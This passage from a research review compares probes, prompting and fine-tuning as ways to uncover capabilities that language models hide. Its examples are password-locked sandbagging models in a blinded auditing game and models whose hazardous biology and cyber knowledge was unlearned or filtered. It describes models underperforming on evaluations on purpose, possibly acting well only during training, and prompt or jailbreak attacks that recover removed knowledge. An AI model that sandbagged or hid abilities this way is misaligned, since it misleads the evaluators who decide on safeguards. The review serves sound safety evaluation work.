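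The margin is the hardest number to justify. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies move on to new models before they have learned what the current ones can do, so known performance lags behind real ability. In the discussion of it, when GPT-5 was current, one commenter said the gap had probably not grown since GPT-4. The commenter suggested bounding the gap roughly by looking at the kinds of task that developers train on heavily with reinforcement learning, and conservatively assuming that models could do as well on messier tasks. The commenter also guessed that using vastly more computing on each answer might bring out abilities that would otherwise take another 6 to 12 months of progress. Another participant objected that such a rough bound is useful but not enough for high-quality assurance, because it can't account for elicitation failures that nobody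 has thought of.

The second commenter seems right about assurance, but the rough method is still a reasonable way to choose *m*. It at least ties the margin to something measurable, and adding a year of expected progress to a developer's best score is more careful than adding nothing. The estimate needs regular revision because it dates from 2025 and depends on how developers train their models.

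Even a well-supported bound is useful only while the model's real ability is below the dangerous level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability arguments but doesn't expect those arguments to remain the main focus. Once models cross dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue that the capabilities won't lead to unacceptable harm. Some developers have already reached that point for attacks on simulated networks. The Astra models have succeeded at such attacks, and a poor score after a different training procedure couldn't show that they lack the ability.

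## Both tests on models trained to hide a capability

A bound based on fine-tuning holds only if training brings out all of the model's hidden capability. Password-locked models allow a direct check, because researchers can use the password to measure each model's true score. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues tried both probes and fine-tuning on such models in an auditing game, where one team hides something and another has to find it. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

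### The rules of the game

The red team, three or four people, trained five models and chose the tests. Two of the models were sandbaggers by the standard described earlier, a gain of at least ten percentage points when the password is present. The other three were benign. The blue team, also three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. It was not allowed to compare the five models with each other, since a real evaluator may have only one unknown model to judge, but it could compare each one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign.

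The tests were reasoning puzzles, programming problems, hard science questions, hacking challenges in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden string, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on most of them. It solved 31% of the hacking challenges by default and 58% with its password. On the reasoning puzzles, it solved 75% by default and 90% with the password. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges, solving 28% by default and 41% with its password. Oak and two of the benign models also had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, so the blue team couldn't treat strange behavior as a sign of sandbagging.

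The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and run deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to sixteen worked examples from a stronger model. Nobody told the team its results between the phases.

To win, the blue team had to assign an overall credence in sandbagging of at least 90% to each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50% to each of the three benign models. A referee also scored how legible the team's evidence was, and every accusation needed at least 4 out of 7. That requirement makes sense for an audit whose findings have to convince people who didn't take part. It didn't affect the result of this game, because the team missed the credence thresholds in both phases.

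| Model | What it was | Credence before training | Credence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look like a large one | 95% | 95% |

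The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. These totals don't mean much with so few models, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its credences to meet the winning thresholds. The reasons for the individual verdicts are more informative.

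In the first phase the team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most confident about the reasoning puzzles (92%), where Oak wasn't sandbagging, and less confident about the hacking challenges (75%), where Oak was. Sixteen additional system prompts didn't separate sandbagging models from benign ones, since some benign models gained more from them than Cedar did. Yew was a copy of the benign reference model with 300 added layers that change nothing. The team still found its behaviour suspicious, probably because it expected better performance from a model with 73 billion weights.

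The blue team had done better in an earlier trial round of 40 person-hours. The benign models in that round had no odd habits, and the team rated none of them more than 30% likely to be sandbagging. The team also caught one of the two sandbaggers, a model whose mistakes looked deliberate.

### Why the probes caught Cedar and missed Oak

The blue team trained its deception probes without any examples of sandbagging. It instructed each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.

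The probes worked on Cedar. Its scores were high on many of the tests compared with ordinary chat and the reference model, at both a middle layer and the final one. No other model gave such a consistent signal. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower with the password present, even after controlling for whether the model had answered correctly. They needed this control because a probe that merely reacted to wrong answers would also flag an honest but weak model. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, as the probes indicated more deception in games that Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered.

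The blue team noticed that the probes failed on Oak. It had tested each probe by telling the model to underperform and checking that the deception score rose as accuracy fell. Oak's score didn't rise, so the team set the probe aside. The later analysis also found no more sign of deception when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. The red team had expected probes to struggle on tasks of this kind, because a model can fail a hacking challenge without stating anything false. Oak usually failed by sending a badly formed command to a tool. That may be only part of the explanation. In an informal commentary on the game, Taylor, Black and colleagues write that they remain confused about why the probes broke down altogether on Oak but gave false alarms on Baobab, which had the same verbal habits.

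The probes gave false alarms on Baobab because they reacted to its double negatives and its habit of repeating the answer options. The blue team could see this happening but had no clean way to subtract the effect. Maple's false alarm came from calibration. The team had judged each model's scores against a small set of ordinary conversations, and Maple's looked high. They no longer did when the researchers used a larger, more varied set after the game.

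The blue team had a high reading for Cedar from a method that had also failed a check on one model and given two other models readings that were hard to explain. The team was unsure whether the probes had learned to detect deception at all, which is a general difficulty even with successful probes, so it gave them little weight. Taylor and colleagues think the team's predictions would have been somewhat better if it had trusted the probes. Checking which words set off the probes might have justified more confidence, but the researchers doubt that the team could have been highly certain. A probe's score is also hard to present as evidence that other people can easily understand.

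The other internal methods that the researchers tried after the game didn't clearly improve on this:

- Probes trained on examples of sandbagging did about as well as deception probes. They responded to Cedar on the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe but not on the reasoning puzzles, and they missed Oak.
- Adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt a habit of underperforming, raised the best score by 9.4% on average where models were sandbagging and by 3.8% where they weren't. Both figures are relative to the starting score, and the overlap was too large for reliable detection.
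- Sparse autoencoders showed features related to errors and hedging in the two sandbaggers. But the strongest feature in the ordinary Llama model that the red team had started from was about refusing unethical requests, although nothing in the tests called for a refusal. A blue team could have read that as a sign of sandbagging too.

### What one worked example did

In the second phase, the blue team chose a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem from the test. The team trained the suspect model on that transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the test.

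Training sharply raised Cedar's scores where it had been underperforming. The gains corresponded well to how much it had been hiding, and the trained model always scored higher than Cedar had scored with the password. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges or tic-tac-toe, or train Yew at all. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points. They believe this result would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging.

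But the password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%. Training on one example raised it to roughly 63%, which recovered about 270% of that gap and passed the 56% scored by the Llama model Oak was made from. The training must therefore have done more than undo the lock. Some of the gain may have come from repairing damage done by the red team's own training, since Oak scored below the original Llama model even with the password. The example may also have taught Oak something about this kind of task, and keeping the best of many versions adds a little luck to any score. The case that one example was enough to bring out what Oak was hiding still holds, but the size of a gain is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding.

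Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the training that gave benign models their odd habits may also have improved their ability, while the habits held their scores down. Removing a habit would then look like uncovering a hidden skill. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one example. Their opponent always responds in the same way, so a model can win by copying the demonstration game, and the example clearly taught the capability.

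Training on a different task gave mixed results. One science example raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. For Oak, an example from the reasoning puzzles raised the score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not improve the score on the hacking challenges. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good demonstrations often unlock a model even if they come from a restricted domain, and Cedar's results fit that finding. The finding did not extend to Oak, which was already doing its best on the reasoning puzzles, so training on them gave it nothing to correct. Redwood Research's first premise excludes this case, in which a model underperforms on the test tasks but not on the training tasks.

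The blue team drew the wrong conclusion from this result. It tried versions of Oak trained on reasoning and programming examples, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and dropped its correct verdict on Oak, lowering its credence from 93% to 49%. An evaluator who can't train on the hazardous task itself could make the same mistake with a model that hides only one skill. Fine-tuning did give the team its one correct catch of the second phase.

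Training the models to comply with harmful requests didn't recover the hidden capabilities of either sandbagger. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had some success with this method, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the training examples in those studies were often much closer to the test. Cedar and Oak weren't refusing anything in these tests, so, unsurprisingly, learning not to refuse left their scores low.

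### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Suppose a developer applies stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on some test. A new model scores 41%, then 54% after training on one example. It may have been sandbagging, or it may have been a benign model that hadn't understood what kind of answer the test required. The developer doesn't need to know which to decide on safeguards. The stronger ones apply in both cases, because the model either could already score 54% or can after a trivial amount of training.

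Removing sandbagging only requires that no model still underperforms when the evaluator measures it. An evaluator trying to detect sandbagging must also avoid accusing models that were hiding nothing, which was the hard part of the game. A sandbagger that hides ten points, the minimum under the rules, can look the same after training as a benign model that gains ten points from seeing an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that training away all underperformance before a test may be more practical than identifying which models underperform on purpose.

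There is a case against treating deliberate underperformance and ordinary poor elicitation as separate problems. The informal commentary acknowledges that a password lock has the same structure as poor elicitation, since in both cases the model does better under some condition that the evaluator hasn't found. The important difference is whether the model is underperforming on purpose, and that difference may hardly exist in these test models. The blue team was partly trying to recover a label that the red team had assigned.

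With a real model, the distinction would matter a great deal. A developer that finds its model sandbagging on purpose learns something about how the model may behave elsewhere, for example when it writes the developer's code. The developer would want to investigate and warn others, and would have reason to doubt the model's other test results. A developer that routinely trains every model before testing might get accurate scores for years without finding out that one of its models was trying to deceive it. Developers can also use detection to check that the training works, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend more research on detection.

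### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) tests which methods recover a hidden capability, but not how to detect one. It uses ordinary password-locked models and a harder kind made with circuit-breaking. This training method changes the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, when the password is absent.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both kinds of model, and steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods improved the results. The researchers conclude that evaluators should fine-tune when they can, to make capability evaluations more trustworthy. A test with only multiple-choice questions could make prompting look more reliable than it is, because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a program requires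 the model to perform well over hundreds of tokens.

Fine-tuning did less well in a later retest. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried prompting and training methods on both kinds of locked model. They used a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy without the password, with training results averaged over five runs.

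| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
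| Training a few selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning did worse than simple prompting. An evaluator who had fine-tuned all the weights of the instruct model and stopped there would have reported 18% for a model that can score at least 52%. The result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the password-locked base model, compared with 1 point for the method in the last row.

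The retest doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally weak. Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from a pool of 400 general-knowledge questions and tuned every method on the same pool. They were also testing their own method, shown in the last row, and the standard methods in such a comparison may get less attention than they would from someone seeking only the highest score. In a separate experiment on models prompted to underperform, fine-tuning on four examples raised one Mistral model to 59% on the WMDP questions, compared with 28% for the better of the two prompting methods. On a Qwen model, worked examples in the prompt did better, reaching 64% compared with 55% for fine-tuning. The retest shows at most that a single fine-tuning run, with settings chosen for another purpose, can fail badly on a model whose hidden ability a better prompt would have revealed. Evaluators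 therefore need to run several methods and take the best score, even when one of those methods is fine-tuning.

The method in the last row uses internal evidence to decide where to train. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head (one of the many small units in each layer that move information between tokens) under an honest and a sandbagging condition. They then trained only a few parameters in the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model sandbagged. For the locked models, they needed an honest condition that didn't use the password, so they wrote the start of the model's reply and used its behaviour from there. The approach therefore depends on having a prompt that already recovers part of the capability.

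*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, also from 2026, describes a more limited intervention that requires no training. The researchers estimated the direction in a model's activations that separates honest from sandbagging answers, then reset the model's position along it to the honest value at one layer. On science questions, this restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs on models with seven or eight billion weights, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. The method also requires examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers had because they knew what unlocked the hidden ability. An evaluator facing an unknown model would first have to find a condition that unlocks the ability, and would discover the capability in the process.

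### What the artificial models leave unproven

All of these models hide a capability because somebody trained or told them to. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made Cedar and Oak harder to detect than real sandbaggers would be. A model that decided to underperform would probably have to work out when, on which tasks and by how much, and that reasoning might be visible in what it writes before answering. Cedar and Oak didn't need to do this reasoning. For the same reason, they may not represent themselves as underperforming, and probes and direct questioning might both work better on a model that does. The researchers built another sandbagger, Willow, which is more likely to represent its own behaviour this way, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

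Other differences could make real hidden capabilities harder to detect than the ones in these studies. The rules barred the red team from training its models against the probes, which a dishonest developer could do. More importantly for fine-tuning, a password-locked model doesn't act to preserve its lock. A model that was sandbagging for its own reasons might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training, then go back to underperforming afterwards. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid producing any good answers, so the training would have none to reward. Neither study tested a model that does this. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) comes closer by training sandbagging models to resist the planned elicitation methods, including some kinds of fine-tuning.

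The sample is also small. Training on a single example unlocked both sandbaggers in the final game, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 22%. Cedar and Oak came from the same Llama model, and Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have estimated a detection rate. Niyigaba and colleagues and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* add more models and more kinds of lock, but neither repeats the blinded contest, in which people chose their methods without knowing the answer.

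The tests were also convenient because each had answers that someone could check and that a stronger model could demonstrate. For an open-ended task, such as planning research, a good demonstration may not exist. Even where one does, a model that has learned its own way of reasoning at length may get worse when an evaluator trains it to imitate another model's. In both cases the evaluator would have to use reinforcement learning, which Greenblatt and colleagues found less reliable on locked models than demonstrations, or training with other tasks, which failed on Oak.

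## Both tests on models whose hazardous knowledge was removed

The makers of a password-locked model know it has the hidden ability. When a developer claims that a model lacks hazardous knowledge because of unlearning or data filtering, evaluators have to test whether that is true. On unlearned models, simple probes have usually found little of the knowledge, while fine-tuning has brought most of it back. More flexible internal methods have found more than simple probes. On a genome model built with data filtering, a probe did about as well as fine-tuning.

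### Probes and fine-tuning after RMU

Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with a method named CUT in their preprint and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in later papers. They trained the model on hazardous text until its activations at one chosen layer moved towards a target representing a novice's ignorance of the subject. A second part of the training objective kept the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

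The method worked well on ordinary tests. Zephyr-7B, an open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although its score on the virology part dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%.

When Li and colleagues trained four-way probes on unlearned models with 7 and 34 billion weights, the probes scored only slightly above chance at every layer. They took this as a sign that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". An automated search for a jailbreak also supported this conclusion. It found a working string of characters within 50 steps on the original 34-billion-weight model, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, they ran this search on only one question per subject.

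Fine-tuning gave a different result. In an appendix, Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a third model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on computing text, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concede that their method doesn't stop people from restoring the knowledge in an open-weight model. The comparison with probing is weak because they ran the two tests on different models. The appendix also describes the training text inconsistently, in one place as general material on topics such as databases and operating systems, and in another as the material on offensive security. The general material could hardly have taught the model the answers, but the offensive material might have taught it some.

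Two later studies allow a closer comparison because both used unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each layer of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU and recovered no meaningful information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

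Deeb and Roger argue that linear probes may find information in a model's activations but aren't powerful enough to detect information in its weights. That fits how RMU works. A probe can only use the activations that the weights produce for a particular input. If unlearning scrambles those activations from a middle layer onwards, a fact stored in the weights may never appear in them, and a little training may be enough to undo the scrambling.

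Jang and colleagues also found that a probe's results can depend on the wording of the prompt. They tested a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM (erasure of language memory), which scored about 30% on the biology questions, compared with 66.5% for the original model. When they put irrelevant Hindi text before each question, the unlearned model scored 57.3%, and the probes became accurate too. An evaluator who probes a model on only one version of a question can therefore miss knowledge that would appear in the activations with another version.

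### Eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared many more methods. They applied eight kinds of unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model along the way for each, and added one model that other researchers had released, which made 65 in all. They then attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself:

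- Two attacks added a disturbance to the model's activations, either where the tokens enter the model or at a later layer.
- One attack pruned the model, which means that it deleted some of the weights.
- Three attacks were forms of fine-tuning. Two used biology papers and one used Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazard.

The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the version of each unlearned model that best combined forgetting with general ability. The original model scored 70%. The share recovered is the fraction of the lost score that the best tampering attack restored, calculated as for password-locked models. The last column gives scores on a conversation test, on which the original model scored 0.78.

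| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered by tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
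| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |

The best prompt attack never recovered more than 14 points. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points from every model that could still hold a conversation, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The model treated with tamper attack resistance resisted fine-tuning, but the method had damaged it so badly that this result is of little practical interest.

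Che and colleagues also asked whether developers could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet, which are the main worry with a hosted model. They used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of the five. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a proprietary prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

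The weaker tampering attacks were better predictors of how much prompt attacks would recover. Disturbing the activations, pruning weights and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to recover more from models where prompt attacks also recovered more. With the Institute's attack, the correlation was clear only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks. So fine-tuning on the hazardous subject gives a cautious estimate of how much a prompt might recover, while the milder methods help rank models by vulnerability.

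All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and 64 of them are snapshots from eight training procedures, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. In the five exceptions, about 8% of cases, an unfamiliar prompt attack recovered more than fine-tuning did, so the fine-tuned score was a good estimate of the worst case but not a strict upper bound.

Some of the fine-tuning data were biology papers from the collection that Li and colleagues had built around the papers used to write the WMDP questions. One step on 64 examples can't teach much biology, but this design can't rule out that the training supplied some of the answers.

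### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their test to deal with that objection, starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true date been 1949. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *θ* is the model's weights after its original training, *U* is the unlearning procedure and *Y* is the answer. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

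Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. They then fine-tune the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. This training can't supply the facts in the fifth group, but if unlearning only stopped the model from stating facts it still stores, the training may reverse that for the fifth group too.

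They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. They compared unlearning by RMU, by gradient difference (training that makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted facts but keeps it good at other text), and by training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format.

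They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test group after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of facts when unlearning had left the model's performance on other material largely intact. RMU didn't remove the dates of events even when Deeb and Roger applied it so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

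The 88% figure slightly overstates recovery because the rate doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%, which is 37 of the original's 45 points above chance, or roughly 81%. Deeb and Roger also kept the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, measured on the test questions themselves, which inflates the scores. They did the same for the original model, though, and neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the result.

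They ran a control to check whether the training itself teaches the held-out facts. They invented names, gave each a random birth year, and trained a model on four of the five groups of names. The model had never seen the list before, and on the remaining group it never scored above 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This greatly weakens the objection that fine-tuning taught the answers, but doesn't rule it out for hazardous biology. One random birth year gives no information about another, whereas real biology questions may overlap in ways that the removal of duplicates missed.

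Deeb and Roger ran a second experiment to check that the test can find knowledge known to be in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half of the layers, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on part of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. After a more extensive search for training settings, the method also worked on a model trained with representation noising, which is meant to resist fine-tuning.

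When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and not in its original training, recovery rates were below 35%, not far above chance, after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The rate was still high after RMU. Unlearning apparently erases recently added facts more easily than old ones, so researchers who plant facts in a model and then remove them may overestimate how well their method would work on real hazardous knowledge.

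Deeb and Roger caution that a negative result doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the others, much as training Oak on reasoning puzzles didn't raise its hacking score. The test is also limited to facts, because a skill such as programming can't be divided into pieces that share no information.

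### Stronger readouts on the same models

Several other studies compare layer-by-layer readouts with fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tests two families of unlearning methods, RAd and RAb, that change a model's activations. RAd reduced WMDP scores of 43.3% and 63.9% to between 25% and 30%. RAb was less thorough and left some models almost as accurate as before. The logit lens, the simplest vocabulary readout, recovered no knowledge from any layer of the RAd models, but some from the middle layers of the RAb models. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the unlearned material, or of related material, fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not.

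The study also offers evidence that the attacks recovered knowledge still in the models rather than teaching it again. Attacks aimed at biology brought back some knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology material is unlikely to teach.

A negative logit lens result doesn't show that knowledge was permanently removed, because the RAd models passed this kind of test and regained their knowledge after a little fine-tuning. *FALCON* (2025), which introduces another unlearning method, relies partly on such a result. When it applied the lens to an unlearned Yi-6B model, the lens performed close to the unlearned baseline throughout. The paper treats this, together with the failure of a jailbreak search, as evidence of "a more permanent and recovery-resistant form of knowledge removal".

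In another experiment on a Yi-6B model, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that unlearning lowered the score on a simple task from 78.90 to 0.00. Fine-tuning restored it to 78.21, but prompt attacks, jailbreaks and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to bring the knowledge back. The result is less informative about hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because an unlearned model that trains on the forgotten material can learn it again.

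Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that earlier probes found little because they were too weak. They also show mathematically how a model's activations can contain information that barely affects its output. A model computes its logits as *WR* + *b*, where *R* is the list of activations at the last layer and *W* and *b* are fixed numbers. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. So if moving the activations along some direction *v* changes every logit by nearly the same amount, information stored along *v* has almost no effect on what the model writes.

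They call *v* ε-insensitive if the changes across words differ from a common constant by at most ε. Let *S* be the sensitive answer, μ its average position along *v*, and τ² the variance of the noise around that position. Under their assumptions, the output carries at most ε² · Var(μ) of information about *S*, while the activations carry at least

½ log(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²),

where *N*(μ) equals the variance of μ if μ follows a bell curve. If that variance is 1, τ² is 1/15 and ε is 0.01, the output carries less than 0.0002 bits, while the activations carry at least 2 bits, enough to pick out one of four equally likely answers. The theorem shows that an unlearned model could be in this state. Only experiments can show whether real ones are.

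Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with a decoder that writes out an answer in words. For each layer they tested, they trained a separate copy of the model's output layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, then checked it on held-out questions. In one example, a Llama 2 model had unlearned a set of news articles, including the year in which a British television presenter hosted a stag party. After each of three unlearning methods, the model gave a different wrong year, but the decoder at layer 28 always gave the right one, 2005. On models unlearned with RMU, the decoders found severe leakage of knowledge that linear probes had suggested was gone.

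Fine-tuning gave the same result as the decoders. All the models that had undergone unlearning with existing methods recovered much of their knowledge after 75 training steps on a small part of the news articles they were meant to forget.

The better result is harder to interpret. A four-way linear probe on this Llama model has about 16,000 parameters, while the model's output layer has about 131 million, and training that many parameters on forgotten answers is close to fine-tuning part of the model. Testing on held-out questions limits this problem. So does the decoder's failure on a model unlearned with the researchers' own method, which trains a model specifically to defeat such decoders. Yet after retraining, that model's knowledge was only 19% lower than that of a model unlearned with SAM, an earlier method built to resist relearning. Fine-tuning could therefore still recover some knowledge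 from a model that passed the decoder test.

In one case, the probe gives the clearer evidence. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stop a model from repeating a secret it has memorised. A probe still scored 1.000 on the edited model, and training on the secret restored it within one to three steps. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step was never removed, but training on the secret itself could have taught it. The unedited model also needed two steps by the same measure, so the step count hardly distinguishes the two models. The probe result doesn't have that weakness, though the probe seems to detect only that the model has memorised something, not what the secret is.

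### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Evaluators can also run both tests on a model whose training data was filtered, such as Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. For *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation, BioRiskEval, and used it to check how well the filtering had worked on the version with seven billion weights.

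One part of BioRiskEval measures the rank correlation between a model's ranking of mutations in viral proteins and rankings from published laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Evo 2 averaged 0.034 at first and 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on viral sequences. The second score was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses.

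Wei and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations of Evo 2 without any fine-tuning, using 5,600 measured mutations, and tested it on 148,505 others. The probe reached 0.159 when they chose the layer by its performance on separate validation data, and 0.151 when they chose it by training error. Both figures are comparable to ESM 2's. Fine-tuning Evo 2 before probing it barely changed the probe's results, even though it steadily improved the model's own predictions.

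On this evidence, the probe found about as much as 2,000 steps of fine-tuning did. But the probe was trained on measured effects of mutations, including mutations in the proteins it was tested on, whereas the fine-tuning used only sequences. ESM 2 had no measurements either, so the probe matching it doesn't show that filtering had no effect.

As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model not trained to model DNA. The Evo 2 probe's correlation was 52.8% higher, which puts the Llama probe's at about 0.10. A probe could therefore reach roughly two-thirds of the Evo 2 probe's correlation without a genome model. The remaining third is decent evidence that Evo 2's activations contain something relevant, which it may have learned from the genomes its developers kept in the training data.

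It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had and how much from the fine-tuning data. In further experiments, Wei and colleagues left one virus species out of the training data and found that within 50 steps Evo 2 predicted its sequences as well as it predicted harmless reference DNA. When they left out a whole genus, a broader group of related species, the improvement mostly did not carry over. In one test, 1,000 steps improved the average by about 20% but didn't reach the reference level, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. If fine-tuning had merely brought out general knowledge of these viruses that the model already had, the improvement should have spread further.

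The probe did better on virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes) than on mutations. Trained on only 37 records, it predicted published values for 332 others with a correlation of up to 0.46, 77% better than the best Llama probe. Fine-tuning Evo 2 raised the probe's best result by only 5%. The best result is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest across the model's layers. All the records also concern one type of virus, so the training and test sets probably contain close relatives.

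These results do not show that Evo 2 is a capable tool for misuse. A rank correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues call the correlations for mutations modest and say the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

The table compares how much retained knowledge each kind of test detected. It leaves out studies that tried only one kind.

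| Study and models | Internal result | Fine-tuning result | More sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, three models unlearned with RMU | Linear probes slightly above chance at every layer | Cybersecurity score recovered, on a different model from the probes | Fine-tuning, but not a direct comparison |
| Jang and colleagues (probes) and Deeb and Roger (fine-tuning), Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU | Nothing meaningful at any layer | Most of the lost accuracy recovered | Fine-tuning |
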